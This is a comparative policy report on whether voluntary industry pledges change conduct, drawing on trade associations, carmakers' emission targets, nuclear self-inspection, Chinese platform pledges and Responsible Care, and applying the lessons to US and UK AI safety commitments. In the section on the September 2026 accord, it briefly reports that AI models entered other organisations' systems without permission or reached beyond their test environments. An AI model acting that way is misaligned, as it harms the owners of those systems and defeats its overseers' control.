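Japan's ministries lost power in the 1980s and 1990s. Schaede argues in *Cooperative Capitalism* (2000) that trade associations filled the gap, setting and enforcing rules of trade for their industries independently of the government. Established firms ended up controlling many markets, especially their distribution systems, although many observers had expected Japanese markets to become more open. Japan's antitrust system tolerated most of this apart from outright price-fixing, according to the bookseller Wildy's description of the book.

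Japanese industry associations could help their members deal with the government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Comments Of The Government Of The United States* (1995) cites a survey by an FTC study group, in which 72% of the associations that responded said that members got easier access to official information, 29% said that officials accepted members' applications more smoothly, and more than 10% mentioned advantages in winning government work or loans. Streeck and Schmitter thought that benefits like these would keep firms in an association that disciplined them. Officials often held positions in the associations and sent guidance through them, so the associations were less independent than they might look.

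The American comments also note that associations had committed a third of the antitrust violations that the FTC uncovered in the previous decade. The United States wanted better access to Japanese markets, so it had a motive to stress such figures. But both sources suggest that associations are good at enforcing rules that protect their members from competition. Associations could therefore enforce an AI safety standard well if it also made it harder for newcomers to compete, although outsiders would then struggle to tell how much of the standard was about safety.

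### Europe: the carmakers' 140 grams

German industry has often responded to the threat of regulation with a declaration. An association promises a result, and the government holds off legislating. Officials counted a declaration by the car industry when estimating the country's energy savings, according to the IEA's *Voluntary agreement of the German automotive industry*. The most prominent European promise of this kind came in 1998, when the European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA) pledged that the average new car its members sold in the EU would emit 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, down from about 186 in 1995.

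The Japanese and Korean carmakers' associations promised in 1999 to reach the same level by 2009, as the European Commission (2007) recounts. Foreign competitors were now aiming at the same number on nearly the same schedule, which dealt with a problem that AI companies also face. The promises were also unusually easy to check because they named the official test procedure for measuring emissions and the Commission tracked the results every year. It applied a correction of 0.7% because the test had changed slightly after the associations made their promises.

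Even so, none of the three associations reached its target, according to DieselNet's *EU* page on the agreements. Zemo Partnership's *European regulations for new car CO2 emissions enter into force* puts the average for all new cars at 158 grams in 2007. The average had fallen by 28 grams in twelve years, and ACEA had one year left to cut the remaining 18. DieselNet gives averages of 153.6 grams for 2008 and 145.7 for 2009. The drop in 2009 was partly due to the recession.

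Part of the explanation is that the target applied to the association as a whole. A carmaker that sold heavy, powerful cars raised the shared average but kept all the profit from selling them. Dawson and Segerson modelled this free-rider problem, but their model included an automatic tax that made each firm's contribution decisive, and the carmakers faced no such tax. Meeting the target also depended on which cars customers bought. The Commission's strategy included fuel-economy labels and taxes to encourage people to buy cleaner cars, but national governments controlled the taxes, and as late as 2008 several were only just introducing car taxes based on emissions.

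The threat of legislation was also weak for most of the period. Years before the promise was due, an anonymous Commission source told Just Auto's *Cars won't make 08 CO2 goal* that officials generally expected carmakers to miss the target but that it was "politically incorrect to say it". The source predicted an average of 145 to 148 grams for European carmakers in 2008, which now looks optimistic. The Commission was best placed to propose a law if the promise failed, but the promise was also a main part of its own climate policy, so announcing the failure would have been embarrassing. A government that has publicly celebrated an AI pledge may hesitate to announce its failure for the same reason.

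In February 2007, before the deadline had passed, the Commission concluded that the EU would miss its longer-term goal of 120 grams by 2012 unless it did more, and proposed binding rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) followed in April 2009 and set a limit of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015. It gave each manufacturer its own target and charged it for exceeding that target, so a company could no longer rely on other companies' cuts to lower the average. The European Commission (2009) then stopped monitoring the associations' progress because the regulation had replaced their promises.

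Carmakers began selling a range of fuel-saving models in 2008. The campaign group Transport & Environment, in *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), attributes this to the coming regulation, record oil prices and the new car taxes. The group had campaigned for binding limits. With three causes, it is hard to say how much the regulation contributed, but the timing fits Segerson and Miceli's model, in which companies do more when a law becomes more likely.

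This was the most precise and visible of the promises described here, and companies still broke it. The shortfall was public each year, but nobody could penalise an individual carmaker for it until legislators passed a law, which took two years. An AI pledge with excellent public reporting could fail in the same way.

### The United States: inspection by other operators

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel set up by President Jimmy Carter recommended that the nuclear industry create its own safety body, which led to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The companies that run America's reactors pay for INPO, which inspects their plants with teams of its own staff and experienced people from other operators.

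Slides published by the think tank CSIS describe inspections by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as intrusive and aimed at excellence, a higher standard than regulatory compliance. Operators help develop the standards, but INPO has the final say. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed the reasons for its success in a presentation for Stanford University's CISAC. Inspectors report to the chief executive in person, give each plant a numerical grade and use tough language. Chief executives also meet at a conference, where those whose plants received poor grades have to face the others.

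If a plant doesn't improve, the institute raises the matter with more senior people at the company, up to its board. According to the CSIS slides, this pressure can lead to a shutdown or to changes among senior executives, and the grade affects what the company pays for insurance. Jack Devanney, a writer who favours nuclear power, says that an American plant would find it nearly impossible to get insurance without belonging to INPO. He also argues that a federal liability law, the Price-Anderson Act, made the operators one another's insurers, since they would all have to contribute after a serious accident at any plant.

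This gave each operator a strong financial reason to care how the others ran their reactors, on top of the shared reputation that Potoski and Prakash describe. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a book about the institute, Joseph Rees presents the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success and calls it "communitarian", meaning that operators came to hold one another to a common standard.

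The institute didn't work immediately. According to the CSIS slides, some members challenged it during its first five years. Senior executives then reviewed it, gave it more authority and demanded more accountability from members. The slides don't explain why, but the memory of Three Mile Island and the fear of another accident presumably helped. AI companies haven't yet had an accident that frightened all of them in the same way.

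The industry also had a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), with legal powers that the institute lacked. How firmly the NRC used them is disputed. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". A nuclear consultant interviewed for E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* said that INPO's oversight goes well beyond the NRC's. These accounts could both be right, since a demanding private inspector makes it easier for a public one to relax. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore oil drilling in 2010, its co-chairman William Reilly said that any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

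Most of the praise for INPO comes from people who ran it or sympathise with it, and federal regulation also changed after 1979, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement in nuclear safety INPO caused. Its inspectors can find breaches that outsiders can't see, because they go inside the plant and know what to look for. But their reports are confidential. Other operators and insurers can act on a bad grade, while the public learns little and a foreign government would learn less. Confidentiality helps make the pledge enforceable at home, because companies might refuse to let competitors in at all if the reports were public, but it also makes the pledge harder for other countries to believe.

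AI companies would risk more than electricity companies did if they copied the institute's use of inspectors from other operators. In the institute's early years, most American electricity companies had a local monopoly, so the inspectors' employers weren't going to take their customers. An engineer from a competing AI company who inspected an unreleased model could learn things worth a great deal of money. Independent inspectors could reduce this problem, but they would have to acquire the expertise.

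### China: 34 letters in three days

Chinese ministries founded many of the country's national industry associations, and officials or former officials have often run them. The associations have limited authority over large companies that can talk to the ministries directly. But associations differ, and in *The Business of Lobbying in China* (2005), which compared lobbying in steel, consumer electronics and software, the political scientist Scott Kennedy found that relations with the state varied with a sector's ownership and concentration and the size of its companies. In 2021, the government went directly to internet companies for the promises it wanted.

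On 10 April 2021, China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) fined the e-commerce company Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), partly for forcing merchants to choose between its platforms and its competitors', a practice known as "pick one of two". Three days later, SAMR and the internet and tax authorities summoned 34 of the country's largest internet companies, including Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and Meituan. They gave the companies a month to find and correct their own violations. Any that continued after that would be "severely punished", according to Caixin's *Beijing to Big Tech* (2021).

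SAMR asked each company to promise publicly to obey the law, at what the law firm Slaughter and May's *Record-breaking Antitrust Fine* calls an administrative guidance meeting. The method resembles MITI's use of requests backed by other powers. Twelve letters appeared on SAMR's website the next day, and the rest were due over the following two days, according to *China's Big Techs pledge compliance after Alibaba's anti-trust $2.8b fine* (2021), from the state broadcaster CGTN. SAMR had its first dozen promises in about a day, whereas a European directive takes years to negotiate and ACEA had ten years to meet its target.

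The letters varied in precision. JD.com said that it would never force merchants to pick one of two platforms, according to the state-run newspaper Global Times. Caixin's *Meituan, ByteDance Pledge to Comply With China's Antitrust Laws* (2021) reported that Meituan promised not to do so "through unreasonable means", which left it room to argue about what was reasonable. The letters added little legally, since the companies were mostly promising to obey laws that already bound them. But each company's name was on a public statement, so none could point to an industry average to excuse its own conduct.

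Breaches were also fairly easy to detect, because merchants who were forced off a competing platform knew it and had a reason to complain. SAMR encouraged the public to help monitor the promises, according to the law firm Freshfields (2021). When an AI company skips a safety test, there is no comparable victim to complain, at least until something goes wrong.

Punishment was the strongest part of the arrangement in April 2021, three days after a record fine, but it might not stay strong. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang told the HKU Bulletin (2022) that China had moved "in a few short months" from a lax approach to an aggressive one. In *Agility Over Stability* (2022), Zhang attributes such reversals to how power is organised. Top leaders hold most of it and can change direction quickly, but they chronically lack information. Regulators protect their own agencies' interests, companies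 give way under pressure, and leaders hear public complaints only when they are loud. Problems can therefore build up for years under a tolerant policy and then bring a sudden crackdown.

Swings like these weaken a promise even if the average penalty is high. In the earlier invented example of a state-led economy, keeping a pledge costs a company 40 and breaking it brings an expected penalty of 50. If officials enforce the pledge only half the time, at unpredictable times, the expected penalty falls to 25 and the company will break the pledge. If the company can tell strict periods from lax ones, it will keep the pledge only in the strict periods, so an observer who checked during a crackdown would see perfect compliance.

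The pressure on Chinese platforms later changed again. Zuo's *Support or regulate?* reports that at one point the Communist Party's newspaper and Premier Li Qiang were publicly supporting the platform economy while regulators tightened the rules on algorithms. By March 2026 there was a new campaign against harmful competition among platforms. Officials were testing it on hotel and restaurant services, with a list of 49 prohibited practices that included manipulating rules and controlling prices, according to Caixin's opinion article *To Save Its Economy, China Must Put an End to Self-Defeating Competition* (2026). The list doesn't prove that any of the 34 companies broke its promise, since it covers much more than their letters did. But five years after collecting the letters, the government evidently didn't trust platform companies to restrain themselves.

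## Statistical studies: did earlier industry pledges change conduct?

Companies that sign a pledge often improve afterwards, but new equipment, higher fuel prices or new laws might have led them to improve anyway. Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of the promise by comparing firms inside voluntary programmes with similar firms outside them. Nearly all of these studies are about pollution. The most detailed are American, because the United States has required factories since 1987 to report their releases of various toxic chemicals.

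### Selection bias

A pledge can appear to work even if it changes nothing, because firms that are already improving find it easier to sign. In a hypothetical industry of 100 equal-sized firms, half are replacing old equipment and will cut their emissions by 10% this year whatever happens, while the other half will cut nothing. An industry association launches a pledge that has no effect on any of them. Forty of the improving firms join, along with 10 of the others. Members then cut their emissions by 8% on average and outsiders by 2%, so the association can truthfully announce that its members improved four times as fast.

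This is selection bias, and it can also make a useless pledge look harmful. If 40 of the firms that weren't improving had joined for the good publicity, along with only 10 of the improvers, members would have cut 2% on average and outsiders 8%.

One remedy is to compare each firm with its own past. If members were already cutting 8% a year before they signed, researchers don't count an 8% annual cut afterwards as an effect of the pledge. But if a firm joins in the same year that its new equipment arrives, they can mistake the equipment's effect for the pledge's.

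Researchers can disagree about a single programme for this sort of reason. Some economists concluded that the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut their releases of toxic chemicals, was quite effective, while others found that it made no difference. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) lists studies on both sides.

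### Responsible Care

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share of people with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes that every member had to adopt.

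The codes contained more than 100 management practices but didn't specify how much pollution a company had to cut. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, note that a company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

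King and Lenox tested the programme on 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, using emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 and weighting 246 chemicals by toxicity. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, then measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction. Firms were more likely to be members if they were dirtier than their peers, were large, or had names or brands that business students recognised.

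After 1990, members improved more slowly than outsiders. The gap was small, about 0.045 standard deviations a year at the company level (a standard deviation measures how widely results typically vary). When King and Lenox compared each company with its own record, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so chance could explain it. That second test is weak because it depends on the few firms that joined or left after the programme began. Neither test showed any benefit from membership.

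Members and outsiders may have influenced each other, which complicates the comparison. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, outsiders' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points in the company-level estimate, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have improved outsiders' performance more than members', perhaps by drawing critics' attention to firms that hadn't joined. If so, treating outsiders as unaffected leaves out part of what the programme achieved.

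Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, re-examined the question using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They thought the production data behind the earlier study were unreliable, because a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

They also dealt with selection bias more directly, by looking for influences that push a company to join without otherwise affecting emissions at the plant they were studying. For example, regulators in New Jersey might press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, which would make the whole company more likely to join Responsible Care but shouldn't directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If a plant's emissions change when its company joins for a reason like this, membership is probably the cause. The method fails if the pressure in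 New Jersey affects the Louisiana plant in another way, such as through cleaner technology that Dow develops in New Jersey and then uses everywhere.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the plants in their sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of that decline.

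The size of that effect is uncertain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft, measured pollution per employee at 2,735 plants and found no statistically significant average effect. The plausible range ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. It is therefore safer to conclude that Responsible Care didn't reduce its members' pollution than that it increased it.

The draft also shows that the programme could look effective without these corrections. Between 1990 and 2000, average pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants and by 2.6% a year at other plants. But members started out dirtier, with larger plants in more polluting branches of the industry. Their apparent advantage disappeared when Gamper-Rabindran and Finger accounted for these differences.

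Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention two possible reasons why joining a programme to reduce pollution could increase it, though their study couldn't test either. Regulators may pay less attention to members, or companies may treat the good publicity from joining as a substitute for cleaning up. King and Lenox call the second risk a "smoke screen", because membership makes good and bad firms look alike.

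Both teams studied pollution, but Responsible Care also had codes on accidents. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that managers thinking of Bhopal may have prioritised process safety over cutting pollution, so the pollution results don't show whether the programme made plants safer.

### Did outside certification help?

King and Lenox thought that self-regulation might need "informed outsiders" who could inspect companies and penalise them. The association adopted part of this idea in 2005, when it began requiring members to have independent auditors certify their management systems. Every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007.

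Vidovic and colleagues compared members' plants with other chemical plants from 1995 to 2010, before and after the change. Emissions were falling in both groups, and certification had no statistically significant effect on how fast members' emissions fell. Members' plants still emitted more than the others. This was a preliminary result, and the audits had been running for only a few years when the data ended.

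*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, also found no significant change in the probability or severity of accidents after certification began. It examined 1,136 facilities owned by 566 firms between 1996 and 2010. Serious accidents are rare, so even a sample this large could miss a modest improvement.

The results may have been disappointing partly because auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, and the standard didn't require any particular level of emissions. Government rules also covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, which left less for certification to add.

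Other audited programmes have done better. Vidovic and colleagues single out two careful studies of the environmental management standard ISO 14001, one of them by Potoski and Prakash. In both, certified facilities cut pollution more than uncertified ones, even though ISO auditors also examine management systems. Selection may explain some of the difference between ISO 14001 and Responsible Care. A firm that volunteers for an ISO audit probably expects to pass, whereas Responsible Care required all its members, including reluctant ones, to be audited.

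In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King wrote that effective programmes need impartial checking and must discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. By that standard, Responsible Care had added impartial checking but not much more discipline.

### Early and late joiners

The US electricity industry's Climate Challenge programme was an explicit attempt to avoid regulation. In the mid-1990s the Clinton administration was considering limits on greenhouse gases with tradable permits. The industry's trade associations agreed with the Department of Energy that utilities would set their own goals for 2000 and report on them each year. Utilities faced no penalty for missing their goals and could leave at any time.

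Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, followed 132 investor-owned utilities through the life of the programme, from 1995 to 2000. Sixty-two helped negotiate the rules and then joined at a ceremony in March 1995, 21 joined later, and 49 never joined. The study compared the utilities' carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity, adjusting for the factors that led utilities to join.

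Utilities that joined did no better as a group than those that never joined. Early joiners had significantly lower emissions, but late joiners' emissions were no different from those of non-members. Early joiners had faced more political pressure in their home states, were more likely to belong to the main trade association, were more visible to the public, and had already invested more in controlling air pollution. Late joiners had invested less in it than either early joiners or non-members.

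Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that the later group joined mainly for appearances. By late 1995, one campaign group had put the utility Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters, partly for failing to join. In October 1996, the Department of Energy announced that members had promised cuts equal to almost half of what the United States had pledged internationally. A utility that joined after that could avoid criticism and assume nobody would notice if it contributed nothing.

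The estimated effect of joining early is too large to take literally. For a utility that began at the national average of 0.69 tons per megawatt-hour, it implies a fall to 0.204 tons by 2000, or about 70% in five years, which a voluntary programme without penalties is unlikely to have achieved. The paper gives the decrease as 14.1%, which appears to be the yearly average. The statistical model compared utilities' emission levels rather than changes in them, so some early joiners may have been cleaner from the start. The finding about late joiners is also tentative because there were only 21 of them.

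A broader American study by Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides drew on evidence about more than 30,000 firms and concluded that participants in voluntary environmental programmes did worse than non-participants, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008). With so many firms, chance is a less likely explanation, but the comparison is still biased if weaker firms are the ones that join.

### Europe, Japan and China

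These American programmes had few penalties and a distant threat of legislation, so their results may not apply well to economies where officials and associations have more influence. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) note that policymaking in Japan and Europe lets agencies use the threat of stricter rules to encourage firms to join voluntary programmes.

*Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements* compared American, German, Dutch and French cases and found that firms and regulators carried out their agreements where regulators could credibly commit to them. Fragmented power and open access to policymaking made these commitments less credible. An American agency might promise a firm flexibility in return for lower emissions, but Congress, a court or a state government could then undo the deal. The independent institutions that protect companies from being overridden by the government can therefore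 also make deals with it less reliable.

The best-known comparison across these economies is *Reality Check* (2007), edited by the economists Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer. It covers seven programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan, including 33/50, Britain's Climate Change Agreements and the voluntary plan of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. Most of the programmes had positive results, but these were small compared with existing trends and other influences such as energy prices. The gains may run out quickly once firms have made the cheapest improvements. Morgenstern and Pizer concluded in *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs* that deep cuts in pollution require mandatory programmes. The case studies cover quite different programmes, so they can't show how much of any difference in results came from the type of economy.

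The Netherlands relied heavily on covenants, negotiated agreements in which whole industrial sectors promised to use energy more efficiently. Gerrits and Oudshoff, in *Energy Efficiency through Long-Term Agreements*, report that efficiency had improved by 22.3% by 2000 under the first round, which began in 1992. According to the text of a later agreement, published by the Dutch agency RVO (2008), the improvement averaged 2% a year over 15 years, "well above the average in the Netherlands".

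These figures come from the parties to the agreements, and the national average is a poor comparison because industrial firms with large energy bills have more reason than most to save energy, with or without a covenant. A more useful figure would be how much more these firms improved than they would have without the agreements. *Do agreements enhance energy efficiency improvement?* explores estimating this by looking at how the agreements changed firms' investment decisions.

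The European Environment Agency had the same difficulty when it examined several environmental agreements. Conditions had improved during some of them, but there was too little monitoring and reporting to show that the agreements caused the improvement. The agency also found signs of benefits that are harder to measure, including shared information and better environmental management inside companies.

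China's Top-1000 energy programme, under which managers of very large energy users signed targets with the state, is the obvious case from a state-led economy. It is hard to compare participating firms with others because officials selected firms for their size and left few similar ones outside the programme. Managers also had a motive to report success to the officials who judged them. Reported gains in energy efficiency among these firms could therefore come from the signed targets, other government policies or generous reporting.

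### Easy targets

A programme can have almost perfect compliance because it requires very little. Suppose an industry's emissions would fall by 12% over ten years without any policy. If its association promises a 10% cut, the industry will keep the promise without changing anything. If the association promises 20% and the industry manages 17%, it will break the promise but cut emissions by five percentage points more than it otherwise would have. So the European carmakers' failure to reach 140 grams doesn't prove that their promise had no effect.

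To judge a pledge, an observer therefore needs a baseline, an estimate of what the company would have done without the pledge. Companies usually know more than outsiders about their own plans, which gives them an advantage when they propose targets. The theory of regulatory threats suggests that they also have little reason to offer more than is needed to avoid a law.

Japan's Keidanren plan gave industry associations unusual freedom. They set targets in 1997, before the government had set its own. Each association chose whether to measure total emissions, total energy use, or either of these per unit of output, according to *Japanese Industries' Voluntary approaches* (Komiyama 2015), a presentation by an economy ministry official. The ministry's reason was that industries differ in their circumstances and in how easily they can adopt new technology.

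Whether an industry meets its target can depend on the measure used. If an industry cuts its emissions per unit of output by 10% while its output grows by 20%, its total emissions rise by 8%, so it would meet a target of cutting emissions per unit by 10% but miss a target of keeping total emissions from rising. The environmental group Kiko Network complained that the 35 industries in the plan had picked their own measures and that those with efficiency targets had also set arbitrary production levels. Keidanren hadn't disclosed the basis for the targets, and no agreement with the government guaranteed that industries would reach them.

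Kiko Network was campaigning for stronger climate policy, so it had reason to stress the plan's faults. But its criticism about disclosure is important whatever the targets were, because an outsider who can't see the assumptions behind a target can't tell whether it is ambitious or the industry expected to meet it anyway.

### What carries over to AI

The Responsible Care studies depended on a law that made companies report their emissions whether or not they had joined the programme. King and Lenox's database included plants that accounted for more than 95% of the chemical industry's production volume. They warned that in many industries "an investigation such as ours would be almost impossible". AI is much more like those industries than like the chemical industry, because outsiders seldom learn which tests a developer has skipped.

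Even with good reporting, people can disagree about how much harm the numbers represent. King and Lenox checked their toxicity weights against two other systems and found correlations of only 0.43 and 0.13, although switching to the less correlated one didn't change their findings. Researchers agree much less on how to weigh a model's ability to help with a cyberattack against its tendency to deceive users. Counting disasters wouldn't solve this, because a company can take a serious risk for years before anything goes wrong.

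The number of companies is another obstacle. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger chose the chemical industry partly because many of its firms stayed out of the programme. In more concentrated industries, they note, nearly all firms tend to join at about the same time, which leaves no comparison group. AI is in roughly this position, since most of the best-known developers signed the Seoul commitments together. Researchers would learn very little from a statistical comparison with the few that didn't sign, so they have to rely more on documents, inspections and individual cases.

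Some lessons carry over to AI pledges. A company's signature is weak evidence that its conduct will change, and weaker still if the company joined after the publicity had begun and faced no penalty for doing nothing. To judge whether an AI pledge matters, an observer needs to know what tests the company was running before it signed, because a developer that already tested its models for dangerous capabilities can keep a promise to test without doing any more testing. Evidence that it delayed a release or added a costly safeguard because of the pledge, and not because of a commercial problem with the model, would be more convincing.

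The certification results also suggest caution about AI audits. An auditor could confirm that a company has a risk committee and a written procedure for approving releases without learning anything about how dangerous its latest model is. The auditor would have to test the model or examine the company's own test results to learn that. With Responsible Care, anyone could at least compare the certificates with reported emissions later.

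## What American and British AI pledges say, and what stands behind them

American presidents and a British king have presided over AI safety pledges, but neither government set a penalty for breaking them. Any consequences must come from laws written for other purposes, or from American state laws that overlap with the pledges.

### The eight commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to President Joe Biden's White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, signed that September. In *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text the White House published, the companies promised to:

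- have people inside and outside the company probe models for dangers, including biological and cyber risks
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) from theft
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws
- help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks
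- publish reports on what models can do, their limits and their appropriate uses
- prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges

Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than OpenAI's GPT-4 and every other model then on the market. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

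Anyone can check whether a company has published a report on a model or pays people who find flaws in it. It is much harder for outsiders to see how well the company guards the model's weights, and it is unclear how much research would satisfy the promise to prioritise it. The companies also promised to test their models, but did not promise to hold back any that did badly. They added that promise at Seoul the next year. Later compliance scores show that the companies kept the eight original promises unevenly.

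### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a shorter document at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 commitments but are not on this list.

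Press reports use two names for the document, which is one page of text and a page of signatures. Its own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes much of the text. Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred term for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*.

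The accord commits each company to four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensures that its models don't hack other systems.
2. **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
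3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the other three layers and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The wording about hacking followed several incidents. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed models reaching beyond their test environments. If the layers work, the controls should catch such a break-in, the internal team and the auditor should find out why any control failed, and the committee should make managers fix the failure.

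All of this can happen without the public hearing about it. The accord promises customers and the public "confidence", but the auditor reports to the board committee, and the company doesn't have to publish the report. The auditor also judges whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so a company with lax controls could pass if they work as designed. Responsible Care's certificates had a similar weakness. The accord also doesn't repeat the Seoul promise to halt development in extreme cases.

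The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. According to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, it isn't known what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

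### What "morally binding" means

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", but no court will enforce it as a contract. American contract law generally enforces a promise only if the other side gave something in return, and the accord doesn't commit the government to anything. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. When Trump listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices and is the most obvious agency to pursue a broken promise.

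The FTC's chairman does, however, help lead the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force began work in October by telling companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This approach looks a little like Japanese administrative guidance. The chairman's two roles could also conflict, much as the European Commission's did with the carmakers' promise.

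The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law, but Trump promised on the day he signed it to "never stifle" the technology. Duball reports that he opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. In Segerson and Miceli's terms, the probability of a federal law was low, so the companies had little reason to accept anything expensive. It may rise when Democrats take control of Congress in January, although the president could still veto a bill.

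### Britain's Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026, King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland to consider whether they could agree on a set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private talks between leaders, then ran confidential discussions. It drafted the ten principles and published them on 4 December (Ditchley Foundation, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026).

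Reports differ on whether any company signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI as signatories. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the principles have no list of signatories. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes the guidelines only as "developed with" the companies. The safest reading is that the companies helped write the principles and publicly support them, which is a weaker commitment than signing them.

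Under the principles, developers should make AI "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keep humans in control of it. The principles also include keeping people responsible for the most consequential decisions, sharing AI's benefits fairly and protecting the environment. Ditchley didn't intend them as regulation. They are closer to a statement of values than to a safety pledge, because they include no test, report or date that an outsider could use to catch a company breaking them.

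Under British consumer regulations of 2008, which Parliament has since replaced, a company that broke a code of conduct it claimed to follow could be found to have misled customers, but only if its commitment was firm and verifiable, not aspirational. Few of the Dumfries House Principles would meet that standard, though a precise promise to test every model might. Since 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for unfair commercial practices.

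### How a voluntary promise can acquire legal force

American law has several ways to reach a company that breaks a pledge, but each protects particular people against a particular kind of wrong.

| Area of law | Who can act | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Federal consumer protection | The FTC | The company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices |
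| State consumer protection | State attorneys general and, in many states, customers who lost money | Much the same, with differences between states |
| Securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission, and investors who bought or sold | The company made a false statement that mattered to investors, usually knowingly or recklessly |
| Corporate law | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | Directors failed in bad faith to oversee a central risk |
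| Liability for harm | People and companies that suffered the harm, and sometimes states | The company's conduct caused the harm and broke a legal duty |
| State frontier-AI laws | Mainly state attorneys general | The company broke a duty to publish, report or follow its own safety framework |

Privacy policies are the best precedent for the first of these. Many American websites published one before any law required it, and the FTC then treated broken privacy promises as deception. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowed others to see it. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the settlement.

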